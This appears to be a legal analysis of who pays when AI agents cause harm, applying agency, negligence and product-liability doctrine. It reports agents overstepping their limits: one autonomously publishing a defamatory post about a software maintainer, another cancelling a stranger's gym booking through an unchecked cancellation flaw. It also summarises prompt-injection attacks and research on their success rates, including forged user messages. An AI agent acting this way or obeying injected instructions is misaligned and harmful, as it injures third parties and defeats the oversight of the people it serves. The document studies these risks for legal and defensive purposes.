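|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply |
| Joint planning | The person sets a goal and the AI agent chooses the means, or the AI agent gives advice and the person acts on it | For badly chosen means, mainly the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained; for bad advice, the adviser's developer or the person who failed to check it |
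| Autonomous drift | The AI agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | The developer, under strict product liability |

A court would use the agent's log of messages, actions and approvals to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would check whether a person had set a goal and whether a chain of recorded steps connected that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary, such as by doing something irreversible, without asking for confirmation. The step is joint planning if the agent pursued the user's goal in a harmful way, and drift if it pursued a new final aim that no person had the chance to accept. Yao compares drift to an employee's frolic.

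The party that controls the logs will often be a defendant, so Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of bad design and shift the burden of proof to that party.

Yao's treatment of joint planning is generous to users. He compares the AI agent to an independent contractor because the user specified only the result. But a victim can sue an independent contractor, not an AI agent. Courts also look at the right to control the work, whether or not anyone exercises it, and a user who can narrow an agent's permissions or stop it mid-task has more control than most employers. Since the victim can't sue the agent, Yao would direct the claim to the developer or deployer. That works if a company built the product, but much less well if the user assembled it himself.

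### An attack on a maintainer, and a gym class

The agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026 belonged to such a user. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. An account on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a minor performance improvement that Willison (2026) judged clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. He later reconstructed the agent's activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his site The Shamblog. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the 1,100-word post eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously.

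The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In a statement published on The Shamblog, he said he had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and had not read the post before it went up. His usual messages were five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the negative reaction to its post, he told it only to act more professionally.

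Yao divides the episode into stages. When the operator told the agent to find bugs, submit code and blog about its work, the two were planning jointly. Writing the personal attack was closer to drift, because neither the operator's instructions nor any facts he had reviewed supported it. Publishing it raised the question of why the agent could do so without confirmation. Yao would make the operator's share of responsibility depend on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. His messages count against him on both points, since "dont ask me" waives the check that might have stopped the post. Ordinary employment law would arguably be harsher, because a press officer who libels a critic while promoting the firm's work is usually acting within the scope of his job, which makes the firm liable.

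The operator had also made his agent harder to trace. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that he rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. A court following Yao would have to assemble the record from the operator's own files and several companies' servers. Shambaugh has called for rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable. Any form of vicarious liability would need agents to be identifiable, because a victim has to find the principal before suing.

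The agent's account later posted a comment arguing that operators are unlike bosses, because a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate. Shambaugh warned against relying heavily on the comment, which gave a confused account of who had deployed the agent. The argument is weak in any case, because an operator can withdraw an agent's access to GitHub or switch it off in seconds, which is more power than employment law gives a manager.

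The Australian booking hack raises the question of authority more sharply, because the user asked for something close to what he got. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes how a man called Andrew asked his assistant to book his morning workouts, and it got round the gym's booking limits to secure classes months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked it to reverse the removal, it could not. Many readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, but in ASD (2026) the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, treated the report as a warning to users.

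The wording of the request matters. Asking an assistant whether something is possible is not clearly an instruction to do it, and ASD says that the user did not explicitly approve the removal. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, which sounds more like an order. Even an order would not clearly have covered removing a stranger. But if he knew by then how the assistant had got his earlier bookings, he had reason to expect another trick.

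Under Yao's test, this is joint planning, because removing a competitor is a way of moving up a list, though an unauthorised one. Responsibility would then tend to pass from the user to whoever built an agent that could do this without asking. Andrew set up the assistant himself with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, so he was at least partly his own deployer. On the employment analogy, he would probably have to pay, because an employee who shoves someone out of a queue to get his boss a place is serving the boss. That seems the better result here, because Andrew wanted the place and chose to give a powerful tool the job of getting it, while the person displaced had no part in it.

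### Testing the framework on prompt injection

None of Yao's four cases involves an attacker, and harm caused by an attack can fit more than one of his categories. In the payroll case, the clerk set a goal by asking the assistant to deal with the inbox. Sending out records could count as a bad means to that goal, since dealing with an inbox includes answering requests. The theft would then be joint planning, and the payroll company would be an obvious defendant because it chose to let the assistant send mail without approval. But the theft could also count as a new aim that no one at the company accepted. It would then be drift, and the developer would be strictly liable.

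The attacker's phrasing could determine which business pays for the harm. An email that politely requests the full employee list for an audit looks like part of the assistant's inbox work, while one that tells the assistant to forget its task and export the database looks like a new aim. The wording would be a strange basis for deciding who pays, because the company's permissions and the developer's warning are the same in both cases.

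A court could fix this by adding to Yao's list the question of who wrote the instruction that led to the harm. It could normally find the answer in the log, because the hidden text is in the email that the assistant read. Yao's requirement that an agent ask for confirmation before a high-risk step already covers injection, since it applies however the court classifies the step. In the payroll case, that confirmation was the missing safeguard.

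Under agency law, a human agent generally can't appoint a substitute without the principal's permission. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update. The security firm Grith, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), described the result as Cline passing its users' authority to a separate agent that they had never evaluated or agreed to. By analogy with the rule on substitutes, the second agent's acts would not count as the users' own, and the victims would have to seek redress from the attacker or whoever left the update process exposed.

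### Ramakrishnan's objections

Some scholars would make users and developers vicariously liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, without first sorting out which acts count as theirs. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this would leave out too many cases and distort others. He prefers to base liability on the company's own negligence.

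Vicarious liability often does not extend to the developer. An AI agent sent to buy party supplies might defraud a stranger in an unrelated conversation, which would fall outside its job as ordinarily understood. A model that someone has downloaded no longer acts for its developer. Ramakrishnan compares such a model to a young man who gets job training from a charity and later commits a tort while working for someone else. The extortionist's victims in the stripped-model case therefore have no vicarious liability claim against the developer.

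Making a developer pay whenever its model behaves unreasonably can also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose the developer could either train the model to refuse suspicious requests or check users' identities before giving them access to a dangerous capability. The rule gives it some reason to prefer the training, even if identity checks would prevent as much harm or more. In the jailbreak case, a model deceived by a clever lie may have behaved as reasonably as a person would, so the rule might not make the developer pay even if it was careless in failing to monitor the account.

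These objections are strongest against holding developers liable, and much weaker against holding deployers liable. The payroll assistant was doing the payroll company's work, under permissions the company had set, when it sent the records. The two kinds of liability can also be combined. Ramakrishnan accepts that the jailbreak example doesn't count against imposing vicarious liability alongside negligence, though he thinks the combination would still skew developers' incentives.

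His objection about baselines is harder to answer. He readily accepts that an AI agent could commit an intentional tort, for example by hiring a hitman, because he thinks pursuing a goal is enough for intention in the relevant sense. Ayres and Balkin disagree about intention. But for negligence, he finds no sensible standard of care for many AI systems. Once nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, comparing it with doctors means comparing it with itself. If a general-purpose assistant that runs a house causes a fire that destroys it, there may be no human job to compare the assistant with.

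The best reply is that many deployed agents can be compared with the human workers they replaced. Hardly any payroll clerk would follow an emailed instruction to send a stranger 40,000 people's records. Courts can also infer fault from the event itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court can conclude that something was wrong without examining the software. This reply works for gross failures like the payroll case, but it helps little with a subtle injection that might also have fooled a careful person. The comparison with human workers will also get harder as fewer people do these jobs.

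Negligence law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to their property. If an AI agent cheats someone to keep its user's online shop profitable, a developer that carelessly released the agent may owe the victim nothing. Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability, which would treat the fraud as the agent's own tort and make a company answerable for it, would close many of these gaps, which he calls remedial black holes. He still finds it inadequate because it would not reach others who may have been grossly careless, such as a firm that botched the model's safety tests, since the agent never worked for that firm. He would rather extend the duties that negligence law imposes. But the law can hold a careless testing firm liable without excusing the business that put the agent to work.

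Vicarious liability would help the 40,000 people in the payroll case less than it helps the victims of an AI fraud. A clerk who is tricked into sending out records does not commit fraud and is at worst negligent. If the law treats the AI assistant like that clerk, the limits on recovering purely financial loss apply again.

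## Negligence when a third party commits the attack

The victims of the payroll theft can sue the payroll company for its own negligence, without relying on vicarious liability, because it let an assistant that reads email from strangers send out records without anyone's approval. The company will first argue that only the criminal who took the records should pay.

### When a crime breaks the chain

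Nineteenth-century judges often accepted that defence and held only the last wrongdoer liable. The modern American rule allows it in far fewer cases. The American Law Institute set out the rule in 1965 in its second Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law on civil wrongs. Under section 448, a stranger's crime is a superseding cause, which relieves a careless defendant of liability, unless the defendant should have realised that his carelessness might create an opportunity for the crime and that somebody might take it. Section 449 removes the defence altogether where the likelihood of the crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant careless. Otherwise nobody could be liable for carelessly leaving a door unlocked, because the loss occurs only if a burglar comes in.

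The third Restatement reaches much the same result in different terms. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits somebody else's misconduct. Under section 34, a defendant whose carelessness combines with another person's independent act is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Letting the payroll assistant send bulk email unchecked was careless because an outsider might trick it into sending him the records, and that is what happened. Suppose instead that the bulk email had overloaded the office network and disabled the burglar alarm, and a passing thief had stolen the computers. The company's carelessness would have contributed to the burglary, but the company wouldn't be liable because burglary isn't one of the risks that make unchecked email careless.

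Landlords have faced the same argument about crime. When Sarah Kline moved into the apartment building in *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), it had a doorman and a staffed front desk. Seven years later, the landlord had let this protection lapse even though attacks on tenants in the hallways were increasing, and an intruder assaulted and robbed her in a hallway. A federal appeals court in Washington held the landlord liable because the landlord knew of the danger and only it could protect the shared parts of the building. The landlord had to keep up roughly the protection Kline had when she moved in, but did not have to guarantee her safety. Bankr is in a similar position because it once ignored replies from Grok, then lost that block in a rewrite.

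The legal scholar Robert Rabin's *Enabling Torts* (1999) named the cases in which a defendant's carelessness gives someone else the means or opportunity to do wrong. But courts have not extended liability to every foreseeable crime. When a driver leaves the key in the ignition and a thief runs somebody over, some courts hold the driver liable, as a federal appeals court did in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), but California's Supreme Court refused to in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Car thieves are equally foreseeable in both places, but the judges disagreed about whether a car's owner has a duty to protect other road users from a thief's driving.

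The developer in the payroll case could also argue that the company broke the chain of causation by ignoring the developer's warning. This argument is fairly weak. An easily fooled model is dangerous partly because some customers will give it too much access, so the company's mistake is one of the risks that a careless developer would have created. Courts now usually treat a second business's carelessness as a reason to divide the loss between them.

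### Duties to strangers, and losses of money alone

Data-breach suits are the closest cases to the payroll theft, and courts disagree about whether a business owes people a duty to protect the records it holds on them. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole the personal and bank details of 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of them to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court held that the employer had created the risk by requiring the information and storing it without adequate security, so it owed the employees reasonable care even though third parties committed the theft.

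Georgia's Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *McConnell v. Department of Labor* (2019). A state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet containing the Social Security numbers of 4,757 people to about 1,000 recipients, and the court found no general duty to safeguard such information. A federal appeals court has since let an employee sue his employer under Georgia law after a ransomware attack, so victims there have better prospects than *McConnell* alone suggests. The 40,000 people in the payroll case also have a weaker connection to the payroll company than the hospital employees had to the hospital, because most of them work for the company's clients and never chose to give it their data.

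The developer is even further from liability, because it never held the records and courts are reluctant to hold a seller liable for what strangers do with an ordinary product. Ramakrishnan quotes the third Restatement's commentary, which gives the example of courts excusing car dealers from checking that their customers hold a driving licence. But he does not think this should exempt AI developers entirely, and he calls it indefensible to argue, as some in the industry do, that only those who build particular applications should be liable.

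Most of the $10 million loss is also purely financial, and courts often refuse to make a careless party compensate others for that kind of loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that lost money relying on a carelessly prepared audit report could not recover from the accountants because it was not their client and had no special relationship with them. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock that carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller did not have to compensate the people who had chartered the ship and lost the use of it. Judges fear that without this rule, one careless act could make someone liable to an unlimited number of strangers. The *Dittman* court avoided the rule by holding that the employer's duty existed independently of any contract, but courts in other states have applied the rule to data breaches.

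Ramakrishnan shows how badly the rule fits AI agents with a story about a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying things that sound like market tips. A listener who loses money by following them has no claim against the trader, and under existing doctrine, a court has no way to distinguish the parrot from an AI agent that defrauds people.

He proposes that courts recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He relies partly on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A developer is more closely connected to its model than a bank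 is to an employee, because the developer made the model and its dispositions.

This new duty would help the clinic in the jailbreak case. Ramakrishnan notes that tort law currently offers little to a business that spent a lot of money investigating an agent's repeated entry into its database if the agent damaged nothing. He would borrow the standard from the federal anti-hacking statute. The payroll victims would gain less, because a clerk who falls for a trick commits no crime or intentional tort. Ramakrishnan also sees a good case for a duty not to release models that publish private information given to them in confidence, but this assistant sent the records to one criminal rather than publishing them, so a court would have to extend the duty further.

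### How often injection succeeds

If a court finds a duty, the victims must still show that the defendant took less than reasonable care. That is hard to judge when nobody can fully stop the attack. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, writes in the Law360 article *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The answer depends partly on how large the remaining risk is.

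*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent an innocent task, such as checking for urgent email, and let the participant write part of something the agent would read. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing this in its reply to the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to 8.5% for the least resistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

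These percentages don't measure the chance that a given company will suffer a theft. The participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. Few real attackers would know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message. But a real attacker can adapt over several exchanges and may not care whether the user finds out afterwards.

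In Anthropic's own tests of later models, the success of attacks depended heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Given 200 attempts, the attacker got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By May, a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 faced an attacker that rewrote its attacks as it went, and gave way to 31.5% of individual attempts without safeguards but only 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat.

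Newer models seem to resist injection even better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that, for the GPT-5.6 generation, attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat. This is a problem for deployers because an email assistant mostly reads outside content.

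Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant, also running on Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. He agrees that developers' training has made injection much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next one will fail. If a criminal obtains 40,000 people's records from a payroll company, for example, the company can't undo the disclosure.

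### Care when no model is immune

An agent often can't tell a legitimate request from a false one with the information it has. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the statement is true but not if an attacker made it up. Filtering out anything that looks like a command won't help, because the email contains only a claim.

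The formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, an email contains a genuine request, and in the other, an attacker has produced the same email. The agent must therefore comply with the same probability, *p*, in both. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other.

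In an experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one AI model write emails to trick an email assistant into sending a message its user had not authorised. The attacking model knew the assistant's standing instructions and could revise its emails after each failure, making up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, whereas unrevised emails succeeded in under 1%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. Two programs for detecting injections did little better than chance at recognising emails that falsely claimed authority.

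The paper's title goes further than its proof. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not establish that two indistinguishable situations will always exist, because this depends on what the agent can verify. An agent may be able to tell the situations apart if it can check the sender's identity cryptographically, look up the approval in the company's records or ask the user. Each check adds some burden, and no set of checks covers every story an attacker could invent. But negligence law can require a company to verify the few requests that would be disastrous if they were false, without requiring it to catch every false story.

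The British government's National Cyber Security Centre has published similar advice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which hackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection by separating commands from data. Language models don't separate the two, so he thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He calls these models "inherently confusable" and advises businesses that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using them.

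David C mainly recommends limiting what a confused model can do, using ordinary software that instructions in an email cannot override. When a model reads material from someone, its powers should drop to those the business would give that person. The payroll company would never let a member of the public open 40,000 wage records, so its assistant should not be able to open them while handling an email from one. He also recommends logging the agent's actions and investigating failed ones, because attackers usually need several tries.

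Limiting what a fooled model can reach is the deployer's job, so buying the most robust model available isn't enough of a defense. The deployer had warning, both from the developer and from published advice such as David C's, that even the best model sometimes fails. A developer isn't careless merely because someone hijacked its model. It would be careless if it hid the test results or if its model was far easier to hijack than it should have been.

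What counts as reasonable care is still unsettled. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms for these are still emerging. But the lack of a norm is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires.

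### Hand's test on the payroll case

Hand also wrote the best-known formula for reasonable care. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board to raise the alarm. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident, *P*, the size of the resulting loss, *L*, and the burden of adequate precautions, *B*. Omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare the burden of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss.

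Suppose, using illustrative figures, the payroll company could require a person to approve any bulk release of records, at a cost of $150,000 a year in staff time and delay. Without this step, it faces a 5% chance each year of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000. With it, the chance falls to 1% and the expected loss to $100,000. Omitting the step is negligent because the company could spend $150,000 to reduce its expected loss by $400,000.

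The developer could retrain its model to resist injection better. Suppose this costs $30 million and reduces the expected loss of each of 1,000 deployers by $20,000. The total saving is $20 million, less than the cost, so the developer is not negligent if it skips the retraining. If it had 2,000 deployers, or if the retrained model stayed in service for two years and saved each deployer $20,000 in each year, the saving would be $40 million and the developer would be negligent.

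These figures also bear on causation. The approval step prevents four out of five such thefts, so if the company omits it and a theft follows, there is an 80% chance that the step would have prevented that theft. That easily meets the civil standard of more likely than not. Retraining reduces the expected loss by $20,000 for a deployer facing the 5% risk of a $10 million loss, which means it lowers the risk only to 4.8%. It therefore has just a 4% chance of preventing any particular theft. A victim suing the developer for not retraining would probably lose on causation, even if retraining had been worth its cost.

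The victims' lawyers can choose which omission to complain about, and the failure to retrain the model is a poor choice. They could instead point to the developer's failure to ship the model with a default setting that requires approval before any bulk email. Each company that adopted the approval step because of this default would be $250,000 a year better off after paying for it. If the setting cost the developer $2 million, the gains to eight such companies would cover that cost within a year. A developer may therefore be careless in how it packages a model even if it took every sensible precaution in training.

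Judges rarely ask jurors to calculate with the formula, and nobody knows the real probabilities with much confidence. They can't be taken from the competition results, which measure how often attacks succeed, not how often people attempt them. The formula is still useful, because a jury doesn't need precise figures to find that the payroll company should have had an approval step. The step would be worth its cost even if the chance of a theft were less than half as high as assumed.

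### The case for negligence

Suppose the payroll company had installed the approval step and the theft had happened anyway. The company would not have been negligent, so the victims would bear the loss unless some other rule entitled them to compensation. At a 1% chance of theft each year, their expected loss would be $100,000 a year even though the company was careful. Hawthorne's doubt about negligence is strongest in this case, and it is one reason some scholars want developers to pay without proof of fault.

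Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence has gaps but prefers it to the alternatives, partly because it applies to almost anything a developer might do carelessly. It covers a model that escapes while the developer is using it internally, one stolen because of poor security, and one released for free. Product liability might not cover any of these.

His other main argument concerns benefits to people other than the developer. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can infect far more computers. A rule that made developers pay for every misuse would make them pay in both cases, even though many other people benefited from the same abilities. He expects that developers would then make their models refuse too much, including questions about safe doses of a common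 medicine. Under negligence, a developer pays only if providing the ability was unjustified, and judges can dismiss weak claims early.

This argument has less force in the payroll case than in his examples. Nobody benefits from an assistant's readiness to obey hidden instructions in a stranger's email. But people do benefit from an assistant that acts on email, and a developer worried about liability might make it so suspicious that it ignored genuine requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a version of this trade-off without any liability. When they asked two models to summarise emails and report suspicious ones, the one specially trained against injection reported 55% of the attacks and the ordinary one reported 90%, though neither obeyed any of them.

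### The malfunction doctrine

Negligence can be expensive to prove. The developer holds the evidence about how it trained and tested its model, and many of the experts who could explain that evidence have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan proposes that a victim who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned should be able to reach the jury without further proof of breach. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to find for the victim. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

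The proposal extends an old legal rule called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court allowed an inference of negligence because barrels don't normally fall out of windows when handled carefully. American courts use a similar doctrine for defective products.

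Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could define a malfunction either as conduct that would have been a serious crime or intentional tort if a person had done it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety held by the model's user or by third parties. He considers the objection that easier proof would give victims' lawyers less reason to uncover and publicise a company's failings. He replies that it would be unfair to burden victims who have good claims in order to benefit the public, and that lawyers will keep investigating anyway because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages.

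Whether a hijacked agent malfunctioned can depend on which definition is used. If the payroll assistant is like a deceived clerk, it did not malfunction under the first definition. It did under the second, because everyone concerned expects a payroll assistant not to send their records to a stranger. The second definition therefore suits hijackings better, but it raises another problem. Ramakrishnan justifies the inference by saying that an egregious malfunction is strong evidence that the developer skipped a precaution or knowingly released a dangerous model. If careful developers' models also get hijacked, a hijacking is weaker evidence of either.

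The Anthropic figures give a rough idea of how much weaker the inference of carelessness is, if we treat missing safeguards as carelessness. A single attack on the Opus 4.8 browser agent was 63 times as likely to succeed without safeguards as with them. Jurors who started out thinking the safeguards were equally likely to be on or off should conclude from one successful attack that there was a 98% chance they were off. For Opus 4.6, an attacker with 200 attempts was only 1.4 times as likely to succeed without safeguards, so the same jurors should put the chance at just 58%.

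Courts could therefore infer negligence by the developer when the first crude attempt to hijack an agent succeeded, and ask for more evidence when the attacker was persistent. The agent's log will often show how many attempts the attacker made. A long run of failed attempts may suggest negligent monitoring, because whoever was watching the agent had a long time to notice them.

The inference of negligence is more convincing against the payroll company than against the developer. Models get hijacked even when developers are careful, but a hijacked assistant can't send out 40,000 records unless somebody has given it the power to do so. The victims hardly need the inference here, since they can prove directly that there was no approval step. The inference would help them more if the company had kept no record of the assistant's permissions.

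In the jailbreak case, the doctrine conflicts with Ramakrishnan's wish to protect developers from weak claims about misuse. Breaking into a clinic would be a crime if a person did it knowingly, so under the first definition the clinic's claim could reach a jury even though the developer's safeguards were running. It would be sensible to apply the doctrine only when the agent acts against its own user's wishes. This would exclude the jailbreak, where the agent did what its user wanted, and the clinic would have to prove that the developer had neglected some precaution. It would also exclude the stripped-model case, where the extortionist removed the refusals himself, so his success is not evidence of how carefully the developer trained them.

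The loose-instruction case fits the doctrine best. No attacker deceived the agent and its user did not want a break-in, so the most likely explanations are that the developer trained or tested it badly, or that whoever set it up gave it too much freedom. If a company sold the agent as a finished product, the owner of the booking system should be able to get a claim against that company to a jury with the break-in as the only evidence of breach. But the doctrine would settle only breach. If the agent damaged nothing and the owner only lost bookings and paid for an investigation, the rule on purely financial loss could still defeat the claim.

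## When an agent that can be hijacked is a defective product

Under product liability law, the seller of a defective product can owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas a negligence claim depends on how the developer behaved. Product liability might therefore help the payroll victims when an attacker has hijacked a careful developer's model.

Courts developed product liability in response to new technologies, as the law professor Catherine Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only a seller he had a contract with. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the company that made his car, although he had bought it from a dealer. Mass production later led courts to hold manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, and the Restatement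 (Second) of Torts adopted that rule in 1965.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its blueprint, like a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. It has a design defect if the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous. It has a warning defect if the manufacturer failed to tell people about a risk that wasn't obvious.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The 1998 Restatement on product liability requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk while keeping the product useful. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this demanding version,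 though most now weigh risks and benefits in some way. California law is more favorable to claimants. Under a jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, once the claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Manufacturing defects will be rare in AI because every copy of a model normally has the same parameters. The payroll assistant worked as its makers built it to. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that the 1998 Restatement's definition of a malfunction as a departure from the design doesn't account for this difference from physical goods. The paper proposes reviving the consumer-expectations test for AI.

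### Whether an AI agent is a product

The 1998 Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible thing, which a hosted model is not. The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its characters at length, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims. Courts don't treat ideas or words as products, but the judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its alleged design flaws, such as not checking users' ages and giving characters human mannerisms. The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

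The ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as taking an approach that judges had developed for social media and extending it to standalone AI. McWaters and Stubblefield's *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026) likewise describes courts using the language of the social media cases in a growing number of AI suits. But the social media rulings conflict. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product claims about particular features. A Missouri appeals court held in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) that a ride-hailing app is a product. Ramakrishnan calls the question unsettled.

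An agent should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is. The payroll victims complain that the assistant sent an email, and no idea or opinion in that email harmed them.

The victims have more trouble finding a seller. The payroll company built the assistant for its own use and sold its clients a service, so American product liability probably doesn't apply to it. The developer sold only access to the model, which is one component of the assistant. The victims can therefore bring a product liability claim against the company that supplied the model, but probably not against the one that decided what the assistant could do. If the payroll company had bought a finished assistant from a software vendor, the victims could sue the vendor over the whole design.

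### The payroll assistant under the design tests

The consumer-expectations test could help people whose records a payroll assistant sends to a stranger, since nobody expects it to do that. However, courts sometimes consider only what the buyer expected. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the fertilizer in the bomb. They lost, partly because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court following that reasoning could find that the payroll company, having read the developer's warning, got the model it expected. Ramakrishnan objects that the injured person's reasonable expectations should count, which seems right when the buyer faces so little of the danger.

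Under the alternative-design test, the result depends on whether the product is the agent or the model. The obvious alternative to a finished agent is the same agent with an approval step before it releases records in bulk. An approval step isn't part of a bare model, so the victims would have to point to a model that is harder to fool. If the failure rates in the hijacking competition described earlier held for a real attacker who tried only once, the most resistant model would have prevented roughly 94% of the thefts that succeeded against the weakest one. The seller of the weaker model would reply that its rival's model differs in price and ability, which makes it another product rather than an alternative design.

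### A weakness that every model shares

A claimant can't use that argument against the seller of the most resistant model on the market, because even if that model can be fooled, there is no safer one to identify. The 1998 Restatement leaves room for an exception where a design is manifestly unreasonable, but its commentary describes very dangerous products with little social value, and an email assistant is plainly useful. The consumer-expectations test doesn't require the claimant to identify a safer model, since an entire industry can sell something less safe than people expect.

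*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) makes a bolder proposal to treat the choice of a generative model for high-stakes legal research as a possible design defect. In the paper's example, a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a case in April 2026 after he admitted that CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters research tool, had invented quotations. He lost his fee, but Thomson Reuters, which had advertised the tool's reliability, was not a party to any proceeding.

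Their argument can't apply to every use of a language model, because reading and answering ordinary email requires something like one. But ordinary software, rather than the model, can control the release of 40,000 records, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advised. A model is not defective merely because an attacker can fool it, but the case for calling an agent defective is much stronger if its safety depends on nobody ever fooling the model.

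The developer will also rely on its warning. This probably defeats a claim of inadequate warning if the developer explained how often attacks succeed and which permissions to withhold. A vague sentence about hidden instructions would be a weaker defense. Under the commentary to the 1998 Restatement, even a good warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. The 40,000 people never saw the warning and could not have acted on it.

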